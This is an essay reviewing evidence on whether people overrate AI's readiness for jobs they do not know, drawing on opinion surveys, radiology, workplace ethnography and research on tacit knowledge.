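# Why non-experts overestimate AI readiness for unfamiliar occupations

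## What it means to say that AI is ready for a job

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write software, prove theorems and draft business plans, and much of the public argument about them concerns which occupations they could take over and how soon. People often say that AI could do almost any job except their own.

Rupert (2026) writes that backend engineers on software teams (who build the servers and databases behind a website) feel that AI has solved frontend engineering (the part that visitors see), while frontend engineers regard the backend as easy work for an AI agent. Designers and engineers think similarly about each other's work. Fortune reported that Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, suggested on a podcast that venture capital might be one of the last fields left to people once AI has automated the rest. In *The Exceptionalism Trap*,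 Requarth adds doctors, accountants, an attorney writing about judges and the president of a screenwriters' union, who each give a reason why the work they discuss needs a human. People make similar distinctions within professions, and Requarth describes oncologists who insist that they treat people while radiologists just analyse images.

These are anecdotes from people who had a reason to speak up. Someone who thinks AI could do their job well is less likely to write an essay about it. Still, the remark suggests a testable claim: the less people know about a job, the more ready they think AI is for it.

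The remark does not establish the claim. Suppose a designer thinks AI can do engineering but not design, and an engineer thinks the reverse. If AI can do neither job, each is right about their own work and wrong about the other's, as the claim predicts. If AI can do both jobs, each is wrong about their own work and right about the other's. If AI can do only one of the jobs, one person is right about both and the other is wrong about both. A commenter on Requarth's essay asked why anyone would trust people about fields they do not know and distrust them about the fields they do. That is a reasonable place to start, but it is an argument about who is better placed to judge, and it does not establish what AI can do.

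The claim is also about knowledge of the job, not knowledge of AI. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), found that non-experts expected automation to threaten more occupations than AI and robotics specialists did. This finding doesn't support the claim, because nothing suggests that the specialists, who knew more about AI and robotics, also knew more about the 70 occupations in the study.

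### Four questions about AI and a job

People who argue about AI and work tend to slide between four questions:

1. Can AI do a particular task within the job?
2. Can AI do the whole job to the acceptance standard, meaning the quality at which an experienced and respected person in that job would use or sign off the work without redoing it?
3. Will employers adopt AI for the job?
4. Will people lose their jobs?

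An AI system is ready for a job if it can do all of the job's work to the required standard without a person correcting or finishing it. This definition does not cover what employers choose to do or what happens to employment afterwards.

Radiology shows how much the four answers can differ. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI and later a Nobel laureate, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. Matt Robinson revisits this prediction in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*

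AI can do tasks within radiology, but not the whole job. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, including tools that spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs and help draft reports. Radiologists also check what they see against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, communicate the result and sign the report. AI has taken over parts of this work without replacing the radiologist. It is now an established part of medical imaging, but hospitals use it alongside radiologists. Rather than losing jobs, radiologists are in greater demand than before, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

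Robinson concludes that Hinton was not wrong about the technology. That seems fair for the tasks, but a long list of cleared products cannot show that any system could do a full day of a radiologist's work to a standard a radiologist would accept. Employment figures cannot settle whether AI is ready for a job either. The shortage of radiologists is weak evidence because it is partly due to an ageing population that needs more scans. If demand had fallen instead, hospitals might have cut posts without any change in what AI could do.

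The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu write in their book *Messy Jobs* (2026) that "AI can automate a task inside a job without automating the entire job" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review). In Denmark, researchers at the AI research centre CAISA have warned that the public reads figures for how many tasks AI could automate as forecasts of lost jobs (Morsing, 2026, *Vi ved ikke, hvor mange job AI vil koste*).

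An AI can also be ready for a job without being adopted. Requarth points out that an AI might diagnose cancer better than a doctor, but the patient might still want a person in the room to give the result. A hospital could keep its doctors for that reason without misjudging the AI.

People who know AI well often confuse its ability to do a job with actual job losses. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, writes that almost everyone he knows in San Francisco's technology circles believes AI's main economic effect is to displace workers, and that most of them take this on faith, without concrete arguments. So far the losses look small. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed US adults in which about 3% had lost a job to AI and 6% had moved into a role that AI created. However, a poll of employed people misses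 anyone who lost a job to AI and has not found another.

The same ambiguity makes surveys hard to compare. Fortune (2016) reported a Pew survey in which 80% of Americans said their own profession would last 50 years largely unchanged. They were predicting that an occupation would survive, and a person could predict that while believing that AI could do the work. A study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, reported in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, measured worry about job losses. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) asked tax advisers what share of the tasks in tax-related jobs machines could do.

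For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They tried to separate whether machines could do a job from whether they would be used for it, telling respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption." They counted an occupation as fully automatable once machines could do it without human help, and do it better and more cheaply than people. This standard is stricter than readiness, which does not require machines to be better or cheaper than people.

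Even with that wording, the answers were odd. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they are about 70 years apart. One of their guesses is that some respondents took the question about occupations to be about adoption, despite the instruction. If so, AI researchers who had read an explicit definition still confused two of the four questions, and casual remarks about AI and jobs deserve at least as much suspicion.

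### Who is judging

A job holder is someone who works in the occupation being discussed. A domain expert is an experienced job holder whose colleagues accept their judgement of the work, such as the senior nurse whom the rest of the ward consults, or the partner who reads a contract before it goes to the client. An outsider is someone judging an occupation they have never worked in, however much they know about AI. Rupert's frontend engineers are outsiders to backend work if they have never done it, even if they sit next to the backend engineers every day.

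AI experts build or study AI, which makes them outsiders to most occupations. Someone who has trained language models for years knows what sort of errors the models make and how fast they have improved, but has probably never handed over a ward at the end of a night shift or advised a client to settle. They therefore have to guess what nursing and law demand and what counts as doing them well. Hinton knew a great deal about deep learning but was an outsider to radiology. The part of his forecast that depended on deep learning held up better than the part that depended on what radiologists do and how many of them hospitals would need.

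Job holders can have the reverse problem. A nurse may know exactly what the ward requires but have tried only a free chatbot, two years ago. Judging readiness well requires knowing both the job and current AI, and few people know both. CBS News reported in *AI is being taught how to do your job* that teaching AI to do all kinds of jobs has become a booming industry, which is some evidence that knowing how to build AI isn't enough to know the jobs.

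AI research is the one occupation in which AI experts are the job holders. As people in other jobs usually do, they expect their own job to be automated later than others. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey in which AI researchers predicted that their own job would not be automated for at least 80 years, and that surgeons' jobs would be automated in less than 50.

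### What AI can do at the end of 2026

The claim that non-experts overestimate AI readiness for unfamiliar occupations is about people's judgement. It could be true of a very capable AI, so it doesn't imply that AI is weak.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it by working with the company's model Claude. Euronews (2026) ran the headline *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians used several checking programs the next day to confirm that the steps were valid. Three years earlier, AI researchers surveyed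 by Grace and colleagues had estimated that it would take 27 years for AI to have a 50% chance of solving a problem of this class.

Progress in software has been quick as well. AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step work by themselves, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough for the model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the same difficulty, reporting that the abilities that matter for AI research keep growing and getting harder to measure.

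Being good at tasks has not yet made AI able to do whole jobs, even in the field that AI developers know best. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

Results on office work are uneven. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter telling equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan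 from a team of business students at the end of a semester. He stopped the experiment before the business opened, so nobody knows whether the model could have run it, but he suspected that a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a real attempt.

Mollick also had the model rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. Mollick had to point out each problem himself, and the model then fixed it in minutes.

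Help of this kind may be worth a lot of money, but it falls short of readiness because a person had to see what was wrong. Mollick's yardstick is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He acknowledges that this leaves out most actual jobs, since using a computer is only one part of them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work.

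### Three explanations and an opposing view

Three things might lead people to overrate AI's readiness for a job they do not know. Skilled work can look simpler from outside, because practised people make hard judgements without visible effort and leave much of what they know unsaid. Outsiders may also miss an AI's mistakes because they cannot tell sound work from work that is merely plausible. Finally, they may judge the whole job by the few tasks they have seen, which may be the ones AI does well.

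The opposing view is that job holders are the ones who are wrong, and underrate AI because, as Requarth suggests, admitting that a machine can do their work would threaten their self-worth.

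## What surveys show about people's own jobs and other people's jobs

In several surveys, people have rated AI as a bigger threat to other people's jobs than to their own. The own-other gap is this difference in ratings, whether people are rating AI's threat to jobs or its ability to do them. The gap would appear if outsiders overrated AI or if job holders underrated it, so it doesn't show which group is right.

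### Worry about the economy and worry about oneself

In September 2025 the pollster YouGov surveyed adults in the US, the UK, India and Brazil for Udemy, a company that sells online courses. Udemy's *Inside the AI Blind Spot* (2025) reports that 70% of UK respondents worried about AI's effect on jobs across the economy, while 39% worried about their own job security. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* gives US figures of 72% and 47%. YouGov collected 4,889 responses, with a margin of error of three percentage points in the UK and the US, so the gaps of 31 and 25 points are far too large to be sampling error.

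Udemy, which sells training, attributes the gap to optimism bias, the belief that bad things mostly happen to other people, and recommends training. But people could give the same answers without this bias. Suppose everyone in Britain believes that AI will eliminate one job in five, and that their own job is as likely to go as any other. They would have good reason to worry about the economy, because losing a fifth of all jobs would be a disaster. Each person would also expect an 80% chance of keeping their own job, so many could reasonably say they weren't worried about themselves.

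Gallup's US polling calls for the same caution, though the difference looks even larger. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete. Subtracting 27 from 79 would not give a meaningful gap, because Gallup asked all adults about AI but only workers about technology in general.

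The 27% is a new high, seven points above a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026). The Star's *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (2023) reports 15% in 2021 and 22% in 2023, with nearly all of that rise coming from workers with degrees. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults for the latest figure, but only 507 of them had jobs, so that figure could easily be off by four points in either direction.

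Pessimism about jobs nationwide has also grown. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose from 58% to 63%.

### Comparing one job with another

A fairer test is to ask people to rate AI's effect on their own job and on other people's jobs. If nobody were biased and the sample covered a normal mix of jobs, the two ratings should be about equal on average.

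In *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, Barrera Jimenez, Arroyo Barriguete and colleagues (2025) surveyed 201 people whom they recruited through social media. Respondents expected AI to have a significantly greater impact on other people's jobs than on their own. The results did not confirm the researchers' second hypothesis, that people would also expect a more positive impact on their own job than on others'. Only 31.8% of respondents expected this.

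The gap was widest in healthcare, law and public administration, and narrower in technology jobs. It was also narrower among people who knew more about AI, which Barrera Jimenez and colleagues interpret as a sign that familiarity with AI makes people less inclined to see the risk as someone else's. That is plausible, but the pattern could also reflect real differences in risk between occupations. AI has become very good at programming, so technology workers may be right to see a threat to their own jobs, and nurses may be right that AI will change hospitals more slowly than offices. A sample of 201 volunteers is too small and too self-selected to separate these explanations.

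The gap may also appear when people compare themselves with others who do the same work. *Other People's Problems*, a conference abstract from August 2026, describes two surveys. In one, people in the music industry compare AI's threat to their own job with its threat to others' jobs in the creative industry. In the other, students compare the threat to their own academic skills with the threat to their peers'. The researchers were still collecting data, but early results suggested that people see themselves as safer. If that holds up, unfamiliarity with other people's work can't fully explain the gap, since students know what other students do.

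In a March 2024 experiment, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive by a particular date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060 depending on the group, and the fourth read no date. The text mentioned occupations ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Respondents then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would become automated.

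The forecasts made little difference to these estimates, according to UC Merced. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than a warning that AI would arrive in two years. Asking when a job will be automated is closer to asking about readiness than asking about worry is, but the question is still ambiguous. Some people may call a job automated once a machine could do it, and others only once a machine is doing it.

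### Results that do not fit

The gap does not appear everywhere. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, and Jacobs (2026) analysed the results in *What is Work For?*. Workers in the UK and the US rated AI as worse for society than for themselves, while those in Denmark, and especially in India, rated it as worse for themselves.

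The gap seems to reverse in Denmark because Danes are optimistic about their country, rather than pessimistic about their own work. Of the four countries, Denmark had the lowest fear of AI taking people's own jobs, and Danes were also optimistic about what AI would do for the economy. By the same reasoning, part of the British gap could come from pessimism about Britain, where only 14% of people expect AI's economic impacts to benefit ordinary citizens.

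The results for India are harder to interpret. Jacobs warns that the online sample over-represents educated people in cities. 77% had a degree and 84% did white-collar work, the sort of work language models are best at. Udemy also found that India differed from the UK and the US, and suggested that people in a more collective culture see a threat to the group as a threat to themselves. But its Indian sample was made up of English-speaking internet users, so the differences between countries in both surveys may actually be differences between office workers and everyone else.

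The comparison is also loose. Jacobs's personal score combined the chance that AI would replace or significantly change the respondent's job with its expected effects on jobs in their industry. The societal score covered jobs nationally, the economy, politics and the country in general. Someone could give AI a bad societal score because of election disinformation without having a view on whether it can do an accountant's job.

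Many workers do not feel safe in their own jobs, which also complicates the pattern. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked US workers for the probability that they would "lose your job due to generative AI in the next two years". The average answer was 20%. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked workers in 2024 about losing their job for any reason over the next 12 months, the average was 13%.

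The average of 20% is higher than the typical worker's estimate because some people gave much higher estimates. Among workers who did not use AI in their job, 53% put the chance below 5%, as did 40% of those who used it. This helps reconcile the result with a 2025 survey by SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff. It asked workers how likely their employer was to eliminate their job within five years "because generative AI has made the role obsolete". Among 9,146 respondents in 46 common occupations, 39% said there was no chance at all, and most put it at 10% or less.

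Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a February 2026 Gallup poll of 3,717 employed adults (Carrier Management, 2026), 18% thought it likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, according to LatestLY's *AI Adoption in American Workplaces Increases Amid Growing Concerns Over Job Displacement* (2026). The 27% that Gallup found in August came from a question about worry, and people can worry about something they think unlikely.

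People who use AI at work are more afraid of it than other workers are. Hartley and colleagues found that users put their chance of losing their job at 25% on average, compared with 18% for non-users. Within the same broad occupational group, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2-percentage-point increase in that estimate. The more fearful users were more likely than the less fearful to use AI for programming or designing technology, and less likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think that workers learn what AI can do by watching it perform the core tasks of their job. If so, the workers who have seen the most of current AI are the least likely to feel safe, which is evidence against the idea that knowing a job well makes people dismiss AI. However, fear could instead be leading workers to use AI more in order to keep up.

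So far the fear has not come true. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations by the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up. They found no statistically significant effect on job postings or layoffs, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out mass displacement. But it is too early to call the workers wrong, because Hartley and colleagues first asked the question after December 2024 and none of the two-year periods has ended yet. Workers who answered in March 2026 were forecasting through March 2028.

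### When outsiders disagree

A Pew survey suggests that being an outsider isn't enough to make someone overrate AI. If it were, groups of outsiders should make similar errors. Pew asked AI experts and the general public whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in particular occupations over the next 20 years. *Americans worry AI is coming for these jobs*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that 73% of US adults expected fewer jobs for cashiers, 67% for factory workers, 59% for journalists and 48% for software engineers. The AI experts mostly agreed about these occupations.

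Among the experts, 62% expected job losses for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Very few people in either group have driven a truck for a living, so this is mainly a disagreement between outsiders. In Toby Walsh's 2017 study, by contrast, the non-experts expected more automation than the experts did.

Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Americans still picture an older kind of automation, which mostly replaced manual workers, while generative AI is moving into skilled office work. That could explain why the public worried more about factory workers than about software engineers. It doesn't explain why the public thought truck drivers, who also do manual work, were relatively safe. The experts may have had self-driving vehicles in mind. Outsiders' beliefs about a job seem to depend on which technology they are thinking of, as well as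 on how much they know about the job.

### How little people know about jobs close to their own

Heß and Miano (2026), in *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*, found that people are often badly informed even about occupations similar to their own. They surveyed 4,506 full-time workers aged 20 to 50 in Germany and asked each to name the two occupations closest to theirs in tasks and required skills. Only about three in ten named any of the ten most similar occupations, as ranked by an index that German employment advisers use. The index is based on assessments by experts from chambers of commerce and trade associations.

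Heß and Miano also showed each worker four related occupations and asked how similar they were, on a scale from 0 to 6. The workers' ratings had almost no relationship to those in the index. In about a quarter of their answers, workers wrongly believed they would need a licence for the occupation.

Some of the disagreement about similarity may come from flaws in the index. It ranks ship's officer as one of the two occupations closest to warehousing and delivery, and a warehouse worker who sees little resemblance may be right. The workers' errors about licences are stronger evidence of misunderstanding, because whether an occupation requires a licence is a matter of fact. These were also occupations that the workers might plausibly move into, and they probably know even less about more distant ones.

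### Asking what AI can do

The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the questions were about jobs disappearing or people's worries rather than what AI can do.

| Source | What people judged | Whose job |
|---|---|---|
| Udemy | Worry about AI's effect on jobs | Their own, and the whole economy |
| Saad | Worry that technology will make a job obsolete | Their own |
| Barrera Jimenez and colleagues | AI's future impact | Their own, and other people's |
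| UC Merced | When a job will become automated | Their own, and other people's |
| Jacobs | Job replacement or change, and wider effects of AI | Their own and their industry, and the country |
| Hartley and colleagues | Chance of losing a job to generative AI | Their own |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Whether AI will lead to fewer jobs | Named occupations |
| Heß and Miano | Share of tasks that machines or AI can do | Their own, and four related occupations |

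A job can be safe even if AI could do it, as in Requarth's example of the patient who wants a person in the room. But a translator could also reasonably expect to lose his job to an AI that is nowhere near ready, because his clients can't tell that it translates badly or don't mind.

Heß and Miano come closest to measuring the gap in beliefs about what machines or AI can do. On average, the German workers thought the technology could do 28% of the tasks in their own occupation and 38% of those in the related occupations. A benchmark based on expert assessments put the shares at about 55% and 54%, respectively. Because the benchmark figures are nearly equal, differences in how easily the jobs can be automated can't fully explain the ten-point gap in workers' estimates.

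If the benchmark is right, people in this survey on average underestimated the share of tasks that machines could take over in related jobs, and underestimated it even more in their own, which Heß and Miano suggest may be partly wishful thinking. That is evidence against the claim that outsiders overrate AI. But the benchmark is itself an estimate, and nobody checked it by having an AI do the work to the standard that each job requires. If the true share were 30%, the job holders would be almost exactly right and the outsiders would be overrating machines. The survey is therefore good evidence that people judge their own jobs and related jobs differently, but much weaker evidence about which judgment is wrong.

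Heß and Miano told some workers in highly automatable jobs what share of the tasks machines could do in their own occupation and in better-paid related ones. This raised the workers' stated chance of looking for work in those related occupations by nearly five percentage points, from a base of about 14%, and an effect was still present nine months later. General forecasts about AI had little influence in Menon and Zhang's experiment, so a figure for someone's own job may be more persuasive than a general forecast. But the two experiments measured different things, and people can start looking for another job without changing their minds about what machines can do.

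Even the German survey compares what each worker thinks of their own job with what the same worker thinks of neighbouring jobs. A direct test would ask nurses and people who have never nursed the same question about what AI can do in nursing, then check both groups' answers against work an AI had done. Few studies even ask the same question of people inside and outside an occupation. *Beliefs about Bots*, for instance, asked about tasks rather than job losses, but it asked tax advisers about tax jobs.

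## First explanation: skilled work looks simpler from outside

People may think AI could do a job they have never done because the job looks simpler to them than it is. The best-known source of this idea is the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who spent twenty years at Xerox. *Making Work Visible* (Suchman, 1995) argued that distance lets people form simplified and stereotyped pictures of other people's work. The distance can come from someone's place in an organisation, their social standing, or the boundary between a technology's designers and its users.

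### What a law firm thought of its document coders

*Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, 1994) describes one of Suchman's examples, a large law firm that she studied with two colleagues at Xerox. The firm's lawsuits could involve hundreds of thousands of paper documents. Junior attorneys picked out the ones the firm had to give to the other side. An office called litigation support then coded each document, entering its type, date and some of its contents into a database the lawyers could search. A senior attorney told the researchers that for this stage, ideally, "you hire chimpanzees", and that lawyers would then read every document again "with their brain turned on".

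The researchers watched the coding and found that it took constant judgement. Coders received boxes of several hundred loose sheets and had to work out where one document ended and the next began. They couldn't trust the paper clips, so they had to understand each page well enough to tell whether it belonged with its neighbours. Even dates were difficult. If the parties had written an agreement on one day, signed it on another and faxed it on a third, the coder had to choose the date that would best help a lawyer searching for a particular issue.

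*Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (Suchman, 2000) describes document coders who worked on a lower floor that the attorneys seldom visited. The attorneys thought of coding as mindless and as a prime target for automation or outsourcing. So the people with the simplest picture of the work also thought it was the easiest to hand over. Senior managers considered closing the office and sending the documents to the Philippines. The coders still had their jobs when the study ended, having successfully disputed outside firms' claims that they could build an accurate database for much less.

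The study covers one firm, and the researchers openly took the coders' side. Their argument also has a gap, because showing that a job takes judgement doesn't show that a machine can't do it. That hardly mattered in 1994, when no software could read a box of mixed papers and decide which date a lawyer would want. A current language model could probably do a good deal of that work. The attorney may have been wrong about the coders but right that their work could be automated, though about thirty years early.

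Distance doesn't always make work look simpler, either. Blomberg and colleagues found plenty of tedium in the attorneys' own work, which the attorneys admitted once someone pointed it out. The researchers contrast work that others trivialise with work that others mythologise, and mythologised work looks less impressive up close. An outsider who is in awe of surgeons might therefore underrate what AI can do in surgery. On this account, people should overrate AI mostly in jobs they look down on. That fits the attorneys and the coders, but it fits Rupert's frontend and backend engineers less well, since they are roughly equals.

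Outsiders may also underestimate how much human help the machines need. For *Discarded Labor*, Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues collected 179 photographs from 80 US news articles about automation in cleaning and recycling, published between 2015 and 2020. Many showed a robot by itself or an executive posing beside one. Workers rarely appeared with the new machines, though people have to drive a cleaning robot to its route, clean it and do the jobs it can't manage. A reader who saw only the photographs could easily conclude that the robot works alone. However, the researchers did not ask readers what they concluded, and most of their interviews were with managers.

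### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers, notably Erik Hollnagel, would call the attorney's description "work as imagined" and the coder's day "work as done." Work as imagined is the job as it appears in manuals, schedules and the minds of people who plan or manage it. Work as done is what workers actually do to get the result.

More than a decade before her 1995 article, Suchman (1983) used an example from an accounting office in *Office Procedure as Practical Action* to argue that designers of office systems know how important procedures are but tend to ignore the work of carrying them out. In another example, from *Practice and its Overflows*, Suchman (2011) points out that airport ground staff use a schedule to coordinate with each other, but that it also prescribes what their work should achieve. The staff have to get the planes away at roughly the listed times, and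 someone who reads only the schedule will see none of that work.

The fullest study of this kind is *Talking about Machines* (1996), in which Julian Orr, another anthropologist at Xerox, followed the technicians who repaired its photocopiers. The company's manuals led from an error code through a series of tests to a repair, so on paper the job consisted of following instructions. But machines often failed in ways the manuals did not cover, and the technicians then had to work out what was wrong themselves.

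They did much of this by telling stories. In one case, a technician and a more senior specialist had a machine whose error codes didn't help them find the fault. They kept running it and reminding each other of earlier machines that had behaved similarly, until they had a story that fitted all the symptoms. Technicians told such stories over meals too, so the whole group learned about odd breakdowns that only one of them had seen. They also had to manage the customers, who could tell them how a machine had been behaving and needed to trust that it would work again. A manager who had read the manual would have known little about this work.

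Orr's study is strong evidence that a written procedure can leave out much of the skill in a job, but weaker evidence that the skill can't be written down. Xerox technicians later recorded and shared repair tips in Eureka, a database the company set up, which shows that they could write down at least some of what they knew once they had a reason to. How much people omit when asked to describe their work is a separate question.

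### Knowing more than one can tell

Some skills may be hard to write down even when people are willing to try. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but can't explain how they do it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

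The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that the term covers three different things. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates them by asking why the knowledge has stayed unspoken:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. People may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise that the other person needs to know something. A technician who never mentions a loose panel because everyone at the depot knows about it has knowledge of this kind.
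- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is in the body. A cyclist can balance without being able to say how.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people pick it up by living in it. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what other road users will expect and put up with.

Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but nobody can yet foresee how to spell out the collective kind. The three kinds usually occur together. He gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but Collins thinks it can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people in a particular society want from bread.

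Collins's best-known evidence comes from physics. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser, and other laboratories tried to build their own. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and later at the five North American ones that had passed the technique to them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned it or hired someone from it.

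Collins later described one thing they had been missing. He told Toni Feder in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire had too much inductance (resistance to a change in current) for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode, while those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench and ended up with something that looked like a laser but didn't work.

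These physicists were trying to copy other physicists and had journal articles to guide them. If they could miss something so basic, a member of the public trying to imagine a physicist's job will miss far more. Similarly, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western groups took about twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings after someone sets it vibrating, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

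However, the laser study doesn't show that the missing knowledge couldn't be put into words. Some of it could have been given as a simple instruction, such as "Keep this wire short." Some early articles were mainly meant to establish who had built the laser first, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. Collins now regards much of what the laser builders lacked as relational knowledge, which people could explain but don't, for social reasons such as secrecy.

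Written accounts could also make the work look harder than it was. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another group found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it lost perhaps six months and £2,000 through the lack of cooperation. A second British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Outsiders who lack tacit knowledge will misjudge a job, but they may think it harder than it is as well as easier.

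### The illusion of explanatory depth

People might be more cautious about saying that AI could do other jobs if they knew how little they understood those jobs. Well-known experiments on everyday devices suggest that they often don't know. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants rated themselves lower after writing detailed, step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

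People's ratings of their own knowledge fell much less when the questions were about facts, such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all when they were about film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits. The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil think people mistake what they can work out while looking at such a device for knowledge they carry in their heads.

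Applying this to occupations requires three assumptions. The first is that people think about a job as they think about a device, and not as they think about a procedure, for which the illusion nearly disappeared. This is plausible for jobs they have only watched. A patient who sees a nurse take a temperature, change a dressing and write something down may feel that they understand nursing. The assumption is less plausible for a job like actuary, which many people would readily admit they know nothing about. The second assumption is that people who overrate their understanding of a job also think the job is simple. The third is that they expect a simple job to be easy for AI.

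Researchers have tested parts of this on policies and on one occupation. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked Americans to explain how policies such as a flat tax would work. Participants then rated their understanding lower, and their opinions became more moderate. But when Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the work in three preregistered studies, opinions did not become more moderate. This suggests that people can discover how little they understand something without changing their opinion of it. Someone who fails to explain what a paralegal does might still believe that AI could do the job.

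Kayla Jordan, Maryanne Garry and colleagues (2022) asked people how confident they were that they could land a plane in an emergency. Those who had first watched a short video of pilots landing a plane were more confident than those who hadn't, even though the video taught them nothing useful about how to do it. So briefly watching skilled work can make it look easier, at least to people who imagine doing it themselves. The researchers didn't ask whether a computer could land the plane.

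The experiment that would test this explanation is missing, but it would be simple to run. Researchers could ask people how well they understand a job and how much of it AI could do, have them describe what someone in that job does all day, and then ask both questions again. If skilled work does look simpler from outside, both ratings should fall. One reason to doubt this is that the German workers in Heß and Miano's study knew little about related occupations but, by the expert benchmark, did not overestimate what machines could do in them.

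### Whether machines can learn what nobody has written down

Outsiders miss part of the work, but they will overrate AI only if the part they miss is also hard for AI. The labour economist David Autor gave a reason to expect this in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Programmers have to be able to state the rules that a conventional computer program follows. Bookkeepers and many factory workers follow procedures that people can write down, and computers took over much of what they did. Managers persuading a client and cleaners working their way round an unfamiliar room rely on judgement and common sense that nobody can fully specify. Autor used this to explain why US employment had grown in well-paid and badly paid work while shrinking in middle-paid work. By the same reasoning, someone who sees only the parts of a job that people can write down sees the parts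 that are easiest to automate.

Machine learning weakens that reasoning, because a system can pick up patterns from examples without anyone stating the rules. Computers learned to recognise faces this way, Polanyi's own example, without anyone first explaining how people do it. In 2014, Autor thought machine learning's results were inconsistent. In a 2024 essay for the magazine *Noema*, he wrote that AI learns by example and can master things without explicit instruction.

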